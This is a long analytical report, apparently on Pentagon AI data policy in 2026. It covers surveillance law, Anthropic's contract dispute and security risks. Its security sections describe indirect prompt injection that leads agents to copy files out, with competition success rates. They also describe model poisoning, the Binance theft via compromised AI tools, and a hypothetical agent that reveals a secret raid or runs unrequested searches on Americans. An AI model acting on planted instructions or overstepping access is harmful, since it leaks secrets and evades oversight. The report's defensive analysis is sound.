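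Agencies buy other data from brokers. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and brokers resell the records. In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it paid for such data, some of it from phones inside the United States. It kept the US data in a separate database and had allowed staff to search it five times in two and a half years. The NSA told Wyden in 2023 that it bought records of Americans' internet connections, but not the content. These disclosures are several years old, and the agencies' current purchases are not publicly known.

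### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier, such as a Social Security number. The agency must publish a notice describing each collection of such records and generally needs the person's consent to disclose them. One exception allows disclosure to the agency's own employees who need the record for their duties, and the Pentagon counts as a single agency for this purpose.

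This exception permits a good deal of AI use. A personnel officer who is allowed to read a sergeant's file can ordinarily have a model on a secure government system summarize it. But Hegseth's "valid purpose" may not be enough, because the act requires a need for each record and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute.

The act also fits AI search poorly because its main protections depend on how an office looks up its records. Suppose an office files thousands of incident reports by date and never looks them up by name. Those reports would normally fall outside the main protections. A language model can find everything in them about one person in seconds, and if staff begin using it that way, the office probably has to publish a notice and follow the disclosure rules. The office might not notice the change, since the reports themselves are the same.

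Agencies can exempt many classified and law-enforcement records from parts of the act. For intelligence databases, other rules usually matter more.

### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence work, including much surveillance abroad that FISA does not cover. Under the order, agencies may collect, keep and share information about "U.S. persons" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term includes permanent residents and many American companies. NSPM-11 refers instead to the privacy of "American citizens", wording that EPIC criticizes as too narrow.

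Under the Pentagon's procedures, issued in 2016 as Manual 5240.01, information counts as collected as soon as an intelligence agency receives it, even if nobody has looked at it. The rules therefore apply before a person reads what a model has found. Staff must have an authorized purpose for each search and tailor it to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans. If a search is meant to find information about Americans in data that nobody has evaluated, they must also document the basis for it.

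These rules do not forbid AI searches, but they are hard to apply to an agent that writes its own queries. An analyst might record one reason for a task, and the agent might then run 300 searches, some of them on names it found while working. The manual does not specify whether the analyst's reason covers all of them. A cautious agency would make the agent stop and ask before searching for an American who was not part of the original task.

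The manual binds the Pentagon's intelligence components but not, for example, a logistics office. A senior official of an intelligence agency must approve any transfer of a large amount of unevaluated information about Americans from that agency. This could conflict with a CDAO order to release the data. Hegseth's board probably can't remove the requirement alone, because the procedures need the Attorney General's approval.

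The manual is much more permissive about purchased data. Its definition of "publicly available" information includes anything the public can subscribe to or buy. An agency does not need a judge's permission to buy a year of phone location data, though it still needs an authorized purpose and must follow the rules on searching and keeping the data.

### Section 702 and its repeal

Section 702 has the strictest of these rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve "minimization" procedures, which limit how agencies keep and share information about Americans, and "querying" procedures, which govern searches. Within the Pentagon, ordinarily only the NSA holds the raw messages. Other offices receive finished reports, which usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", so a model connected to those reports would usually receive the phrase instead of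 the name.

If an AI agent at the NSA searched the raw messages for an American's name, that would be a query, just as if an analyst had typed it. But a model could read all of a foreign target's email and summarize what the Americans in it said, without using any American's name as a search term. It is less clear whether the querying rules cover that.

In a secret court ruling from March 2026, judges objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written justifications or records, according to WIRED's reporting as summarized in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026). The summary does not mention AI, but the objection suggests that the judges consider what a search tool does, not only whether someone typed a name.

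The administration should have published a version of the ruling by 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that it had still not done so almost two weeks later. In October, Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The ruling does not appear to be public yet.

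Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it. Collection continues under existing court orders, and the law's safeguards still apply until those orders expire, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had approved the program through March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target.

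Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid. Some lawmakers have proposed renewing the section unchanged, while others would require a warrant to search the messages for information about Americans. They also disagree about how well the existing limits work. Congress made 56 changes to the program in 2024, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics cannot agree on how to interpret the resulting numbers.

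In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports an effort to revive the Section 702 surveillance program through the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority takes over. That majority would probably reform the program. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Under such an order, the surveillance could continue without the court review that Section 702 required.

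### One search across three databases

In this invented example, a counterintelligence analyst at a Navy base suspects that someone is giving ship schedules to a foreign government, which has a trade office in a nearby city. The analyst asks an AI agent who from the base has been to that office.

The agent starts with purchased location data, which identifies phones by number codes rather than by name. It finds 60 phones that spent at least an hour in the building during the past six months. It works out where each phone spends the night and compares the addresses with personnel and family records. Nine of the phones match, and they belong to four sailors and five relatives. The agent then searches intercepted messages for the nine names and lists everywhere else the phones have been, including a mosque, a fertility clinic and a divorce lawyer's office.

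| Step | Main rule | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 60 phones | Manual 5240.01 | Probably, if the analyst has an authorized purpose and documents the search |
| Match addresses with personnel and family files | Privacy Act | Arguable for the sailors; harder to justify for every family |
| Search intercepts for nine Americans | Section 702 procedures | Only if the analyst is authorized to use the raw data and each search meets the querying rules |
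| List everywhere the nine phones went | Manual 5240.01 and the Privacy Act | Doubtful, because most of the places have nothing to do with the trade office |

The Privacy Act also restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which makes the records of visits to the mosque a particular problem. If the building also contains a dentist who treats Navy families, the agent could easily be wrong about all nine people.

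The agency collected nothing new for this search. If a person needed three hours to trace each phone, the first two steps alone would take 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. An analyst would do that only with a strong lead. An AI agent might finish in minutes, which would make it tempting to run the same search on every base, or to look for anyone whose movements seem unusual without starting from a suspicion. Much of the old protection came from the time these searches took, so the rules did not have to provide it.

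Hegseth's order further reduces the effort a search takes by making databases easier to find and combine. Agent software could also protect people better than a human search does, by hiding names until a supervisor approves, refusing searches without a stated reason and recording every step. Whether it does depends on how the agencies build it, and they have published very little about that.

### The dispute with Anthropic

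Hegseth ordered AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language, which prevents suppliers from imposing limits beyond the law. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military and intelligence agencies had used since 2024, would not accept this language without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations, which began in fall 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and its terms for the department already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. On surveillance, the company argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also argued on technical grounds that Claude might collect more information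 about Americans than its user intended.

The department held that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Michael, who led the talks, wrote that Anthropic wanted terms constraining the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said company leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for the company's permission during an operation. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

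Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the company's undisputed account, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier could have a veto. He gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

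The surveillance limit was weaker in practice than either side's public statements suggest. Judge Rita Lin found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, enforce the limit technically or switch off a deployed model. The limit therefore probably posed little operational danger, but it also would have given the public little protection against officials who chose to ignore it.

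### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company sued in two courts. It has won one case and, so far, lost the other.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here". Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. In the spring, Newsday (2026) reported that the administration had appealed her earlier, temporary order.

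The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s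 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

Congress may settle part of the argument. A defense bill under discussion in July would have stopped the department from labeling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither that provision nor the two rulings would settle whether the law protects Americans well enough when an AI searches their data, because they concern how the government may treat a supplier.

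### What other companies accepted

Within hours of breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but published contract language tying intelligence work to the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. After criticism, it announced an amendment in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including tracking them with commercially acquired data.

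That wording is close to what Anthropic wanted, and it explicitly covers purchased data. But it bans "intentional" surveillance and is framed as consistent with existing law, so officials could argue that the ban doesn't apply to a search with a foreign intelligence purpose, even if the search returns information about thousands of Americans. Amodei, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that was written before the amendment and later leaked.

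Press reports in April described a similar compromise at Google. The agreement reportedly allows any lawful government use and includes a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. xAI reportedly accepted the department's standard without such exceptions. The full contracts for classified work are not public, and any of these terms may have changed since.

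The OpenAI amendment weakens the department's claim that it could not accept surveillance limits in a contract. The difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic cases may have been who would interpret the limits, or how badly the department's relations with Anthropic had deteriorated by then.

### Is existing law enough?

Parnell was right that much of what people would call mass surveillance is illegal. The NSA may not target Americans under Section 702, and wiretapping someone inside the country normally requires a court order. The department also has a good democratic argument for its position. Voters can remove the officials who write surveillance law but not the executives of an AI company, and a company that can block surveillance uses could also block uses that most people support.

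The argument is much weaker for purchased data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. In its memo to Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency took the position that this ruling does not apply to data an agency buys. The Court has not decided the question. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require court approval for many such purchases, but the Senate did not. That year the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework that asked agencies to take more care with sensitive purchased data. The framework doesn't require a warrant, and a director could withdraw it.

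Saying that mass surveillance is illegal does not answer the critics, because no federal statute defines it. An agency that bought the locations of millions of American phones and had an AI look for suspicious patterns could plausibly claim to be acting lawfully if it had an authorized intelligence purpose. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, the AI supplier would have no grounds to object.

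A less obvious gap in the law is that it mostly regulates each collection and each search separately, rather than the combining of data. In the Navy example, the most revealing result came from joining databases the agency already held. The manual's requirement to tailor searches could limit this, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the people running them. Outsiders have little chance to check that judgment while the court's main ruling on search tools remains secret.

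There is no public evidence that the Pentagon is conducting mass surveillance with AI, but the department's assurance depends partly on its own restraint. Anthropic's contract term was a poor substitute for a law because it bound only one supplier, and the department has since moved most of its classified AI work to others. A statute requiring court approval to buy or search Americans' location data would apply no matter which model the department used.

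## How opened data could be exposed

The main public accounts of the Pentagon's AI tools in 2026, including an inspector general's audit and several letters from Congress, do not describe a confirmed leak of classified data through those tools. This is only weak evidence that no leak has happened, because the Pentagon has good reasons to keep one secret and a model may reveal too much without leaving any sign that something went wrong. In October, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House about its own use of chatbots, including any past incidents that had raised concerns. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they cited a strike on an Iranian school and a near-clash with a misidentified ship, both of which involved errors rather than leaks.

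Most of the evidence on how the data could be exposed therefore comes from audits, tests and failures in other systems.

### People with a clearance but no need to know

Suppose a supply officer with a Secret clearance asks an AI agent why a shipment of small boats is leaving two weeks early. The agent's own account can read most of the Secret network. The agent finds the reason in a special operations unit's plans and replies that the boats are for a raid. The officer had no need to know about the raid and may now mention it to the people loading the boats, even though the question was reasonable and nobody broke into anything.

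Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide permissions uses them for someone who has fewer. Checking the officer's own permissions would prevent it here, but those permissions may also be too wide. On a large network, many files are open to more people than they should be. This did little harm while few of those people knew the files existed, but an AI search tool can find such a file the first time someone asks a related question.

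The clearest public example of missing access controls is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system for combining battlefield data and software. Anduril, a defense technology company, received a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms. In a September 2025 memo, the office of the Army's chief technology officer warned that any authorized user could open all of the prototype's applications and data, regardless of clearance or operational need. The prototype also kept no log of what users did, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025).

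The Army and the companies said the memo was out of date. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most of the problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. dev.ua reports that the Army went ahead with a planned exercise on 15 September, ten days after the date of the memo.

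The flaw was in the prototype's access controls, not in a language model, and the Army caught it before the prototype was widely used. But any model connected to the prototype could have given every user the same unlimited access. The Army found the flaw through the kind of security review that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could shorten. In May, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that equipping every division within five years was not good enough and that the Army should do it in two or three, according to Breaking Defense.

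The DoW Office of Inspector General found a slower version of the problem in Advana. Under the system's access policy, an ordinary account closed after 180 days without use, or when the user or a supervisor asked. The inspector general pointed out that someone who changed jobs could therefore keep their access by logging in every few months. The CDAO agreed to add regular reviews and said it had updated the policy. It also said that an Advana account alone does not give access to any particular data, because users must request each category separately. The auditors rated Advana's "least privilege" control, which limits people to the information their tasks require, as effective.

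Advana had internal barriers, but its process for identifying people who no longer needed access was slow. The CDAO's plans could weaken those barriers. The office told the auditors that the department wanted a sharing policy as close as possible to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose", which would leave little room for need-to-know restrictions.

The basic safeguard is a permission check before the model receives any data. Testers can test this check by planting invented facts in restricted files and asking the model about them from accounts that should not have access. But the software can enforce only what the labels record, which is usually a classification level and perhaps a compartment. If an officer needs reports on one port but not another, someone has to write that rule and update it when the officer changes jobs.

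### Harmless records that add up to a secret

Data can also reveal a secret even when every user has the right permissions. Suppose a shared platform holds an air base's unclassified fuel orders, leave records and schedule for tankers, the planes that refuel other aircraft in flight. In one week the base orders much more jet fuel than usual, a bomber squadron cancels its crews' leave, and someone reserves tankers over the eastern Mediterranean for Thursday night.

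Together, the records suggest a bombing mission on Thursday, though each has an ordinary explanation on its own. The base may be filling its tanks before a price rise, the squadron may have an inspection, and tanker crews train all the time.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Assume that the squadron flies a secret mission in one week out of 50, so the odds of one in any given week are 1 to 49. Each of the three signs appears before 80% of missions. In other weeks, a large fuel order appears 10% of the time, canceled leave 10% and a tanker reservation 5%. Each sign multiplies the odds by the ratio of these rates, which is 8 for the fuel, 8 for the leave and 16 for the tankers:

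(1/49) × 8 × 8 × 16 ≈ 20.9, or a probability of about 95%.

| What an observer knows | Chance of a mission that week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| The fuel order | 14% |
| The fuel order and the canceled leave | 57% |
| All three | 95% |

The true figure would be lower, because the calculation assumes the signs are unrelated in ordinary weeks, when a large exercise could cause all three. But the Air Force announces many of its exercises, so an observer could often rule out an exercise as the cause. The tanker reservation also reveals the night and part of the route.

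A patient spy with access to three offices could have worked this out decades ago, but an AI agent could do it for every squadron each morning. The agent could also reveal a mission by accident. If a planner on GenAI.mil asked which bases might run short of fuel, the answer might mention the likely mission as the reason. That answer could be classified, and the site is allowed to hold only unclassified information.

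In 2018, analysts noticed that a world map of exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. One soldier's run reveals very little, but the map combined more than a billion activities. Strava had removed the runners' names, which protected individuals but did not hide the bases.

Officials can classify a combination of unclassified records, but only if they notice what it reveals. The 437 systems that supplied Advana form 95,266 pairs and nearly 14 million groups of three, far too many for anyone to review. A more practical method is to choose the facts that matter most, such as when bombers will leave, and regularly test whether an agent can work them out from the open records. Officials could then restrict the records that help it most. In the example, an observer who couldn't see the tanker schedule would calculate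 a chance of 57% instead of 95%.

That restriction could keep the tanker schedule from people who need it to plan fuel deliveries. The tests would also miss any secret that nobody thought to include.

### Agents that follow hidden instructions

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot always tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document, web page or email. An agent that reads it during an ordinary task may follow the instruction and, for example, copy files to a place where the attacker can collect them. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction.

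Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to indirect attacks because they collect documents that their adversaries wrote. A foreign ministry that expects the NSA to read its email can put whatever text it likes in the email.

Two large public competitions have measured how often such attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 leading models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the aim was to obtain confidential information, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct attacks 7.8%. On a selected set of attacks, most models broke nearly every rule tested within ten tries.

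The results from a later competition were better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

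The lower rates may reflect better models, but the figures are not directly comparable because the two competitions used different tasks. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. The wide gap between models suggests that the Pentagon should consider resistance to these attacks when choosing a supplier. The most resistant model in the 2026 competition came from the company whose products the department has been removing for other reasons.

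Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 planted documents works is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At an 8.5% success rate, ten documents give a probability of about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, since a document that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures.

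The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent on the Secret network cannot email a foreign government, but it could copy a restricted file to a folder that thousands of people can open, or include a sensitive fact in a report meant for allies. The risk of data leaving the government is greater when an agent can both read sensitive unclassified records and use the internet.

The most reliable protection is to keep those abilities apart, so that an agent reading outside documents cannot send anything or open other databases. But much of an agent's value comes from reading documents and then acting on them. A person can also approve each transfer, though people who approve hundreds a day will probably stop checking them carefully. The organizers of the 2026 competition gave all their attack data to the US and British government bodies that test AI, so testers have good material to work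 with.

### The Binance theft

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, partly by taking over the company's AI tools. US agencies blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied any role.

Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's team. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download a test assignment containing more malicious code, which the company's security software missed. The attackers could then replace legitimate tools with their own versions. By 29 October, they had reached the systems that control the company's cryptocurrency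 wallets.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the tools helped the attackers reach the wallet engineers' computers. Greig's article does not mention prompt injection, so the theft is better evidence of a simpler danger, which is that an AI tool many employees trust is very useful to anyone who gains control of it. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* drew a similar conclusion.

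A military network is harder to reach than a company's laptops, but the Pentagon can learn from Binance's response. Binance said it lost time because its staff had to work out how to revoke access while the theft was under way. Before an agent connects to dozens of databases, the department should have a tested way to cut it off from all of them at once.

### The companies

The companies that supply models may be able to see the data. Their engineers may read conversations to find out why a model failed, and their servers may log what users typed.

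The questions a user asks an AI model can reveal secret plans. In their letter, Raskin and Garcia cited press reports that President Trump spent hours talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if President Nicolás Maduro were captured. US forces captured Maduro the following month. It is not publicly known whether Trump used the ordinary commercial version. If so, the company's records could have contained a strong hint about a secret operation weeks before it took place.

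The Pentagon can largely prevent this by running a company's model on government-controlled networks and keeping the logs there. This works in practice, since the judge in the lawsuit over Anthropic found that the company could not see how the department used Claude. The arrangement is weaker when company engineers work inside military units, as OpenAI's contract allows.

Updates are harder to secure because every new version has to enter the protected network from outside. If an attacker secretly changed the software at the company, the next update could carry that change to the military. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time to look for such changes.

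Subcontractors' software can also introduce vulnerabilities, even if the main contractor's own security is excellent. The NGC2 prototype ran third-party applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. The Army's reviewers found 25 serious vulnerabilities in the code of one application, and three other applications each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment.

Foreign governments may also try to steal the models themselves. NSPM-11 directs Hegseth, the NSA director and other officials to work with the companies on protections, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). One concern is distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train an imitation. In April the White House accused China of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale".

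A stolen copy of an ordinary commercial model would not contain the Pentagon's data, but it would be similar enough to the military's version for an attacker to practice on and look for hidden instructions that work. Stealing a model trained on classified data would be much worse because its weights could retain some of that data.

### The objections to xAI

xAI has attracted the most objections of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The NSA reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The CDAO declined to use Grok during the Biden administration. Its concerns included the difficulty of tracing the model's training data and xAI's limited efforts to find flaws by attacking its own product.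 People who reviewed Grok more recently for the government found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the information a system learns from or relies on.

The article also reports that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in February partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command.

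In a letter to Hegseth on 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked what would stop Grok from leaking classified information. She noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google search results in 2025. MeriTalk reported that she had already questioned xAI's access to sensitive government data in 2025. More than 30 civic groups have urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

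xAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal. It has said that it has a separate platform for government customers and is working on safety fixes, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Journal that the department was "excited" to work with xAI. In the statement the article quotes, he did not address the NSA's findings.

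Stanley made a stronger case for Grok's usefulness in a sworn statement in June. He wrote that the government version helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). The statement was evidence in a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data center near Memphis, which the administration was trying to keep running. The part Fields quotes covers Grok's value in war but doesn't cover whether it keeps data secret.

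Some of the objections are weaker than they seem. The NSA reviewed a version of Grok that is now two years old, and the conversations that appeared on Google came from the public chatbot, where users had pressed a button to share them. Vincent also reports that the version on GenAI.mil has cleared impact level 5. That should mean the basic security of its hosting meets the department's standards, but the clearance doesn't cover classified work or everything the model might do with the data.

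The department could settle much of the argument by showing members of Congress what the NSA found and how xAI fixed it. On 6 July, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again, complaining that Congress had received almost no details of the agreements with the eight companies cleared for classified networks, and asking for the full text. She also noted that one of the companies, Reflection, had yet to release a model publicly, which leaves outsiders with nothing to test.

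### One place to look for everything

An intruder in a large network usually has to spend time finding out what it contains. The catalogs Hegseth ordered would save an intruder much of that effort. A catalog entry can itself be sensitive if the name of a database reveals that a secret program exists.

Advana gathers the data in one place. The CDAO told auditors that more than 10,000 users can manage its connections to other systems, and that there was a practical limit to how many of those users it could review. The auditors were more concerned about 29 people with wider powers. Fourteen of their access forms were for contractors and showed expiration dates that had passed, in one case in May 2019. The CDAO replied that the forms were about four years old and that it had since changed its process. The auditors did not check whether the contractors had received extensions, so some may still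 have needed the access.

Chelsea Manning's leak shows what an insider can do with wide access. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 700,000 documents and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. About 250,000 were State Department cables, which the department had put on the Secret network as part of a drive to share information more widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Manning could open far more of them than the job required. After the leak, the State Department cut the network's access to its cable database.

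Jack Teixeira had Top Secret access because he maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022, he posted classified information on the chat service Discord, including reports on the war in Ukraine. An Air Force investigation found that his superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it properly.

AI could make a similar leak smaller and harder to notice. Manning took hundreds of thousands of files, and security software can flag downloads on that scale. An insider with an AI agent could ask for the ten reports that would most embarrass an ally, read them on the screen and leave with a page of notes. But people often state what they want when they question a model, so a log of those questions could reveal an insider's intentions much better than a list of opened files.

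The department can reduce the risk by showing people only the catalog entries they need, as the Air Force plans to do. It can also limit bulk downloads and require two people to approve changes to powerful accounts. These measures work poorly against someone whose job requires wide access, and a project that combines data from across the department will create more of those jobs.

### The case for accepting the risk

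Supporters of the order have a strong reply to these concerns, because the most sensitive data sits on networks with no direct connection to the internet. A foreign hacker cannot simply log in, an AI company cannot quietly collect users' conversations, and a hijacked agent has no easy way to send files abroad.

They can also argue that scattered data is less safe than it looks. If an insider takes a few records from each of 40 databases, any staff who keep a log will see only normal use of their own database. A central log would show all 40 searches together. Security staff can also fix a flaw in a shared platform once, instead of asking hundreds of offices to fix their own systems.

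Supporters' most important argument for opening the data is that withholding it can get people killed. Before the September 2001 attacks, the CIA knew that one al-Qaeda member had a US visa and another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for them until late August. Both men took part in the attacks. Smaller failures of this kind rarely become public. If a convoy drives over a bomb that another unit had already reported in a separate database, investigators may never find the report.

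Saving lives is a good reason to share bomb reports and patient records quickly, but it does not require giving everyone access to everything. The FBI agents looking for the hijackers had a clear need to know, so sharing the information with them would have passed the old test as well as Hegseth's looser one.

The argument about isolated networks is weaker. Isolation keeps out many foreign hackers, but Manning and Teixeira both took information from isolated networks. It also doesn't stop an AI agent from revealing a raid to a supply officer who already has access to the network.

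Central logging would help only if someone acted on the logs. Teixeira's superiors knew what he was doing without needing a log, and still failed to stop him.

The Pentagon could test its defenses fairly cheaply. It could give a few cleared volunteers ordinary accounts for a month, ask them to use the AI tools to find secrets they have no need to know, and count how many attempts succeed and how many the security staff notice. The Committee on National Security Systems may be able to require such tests on classified and military systems across the government, because the White House says Trump's cybersecurity memorandum lets the committee issue binding security directives.
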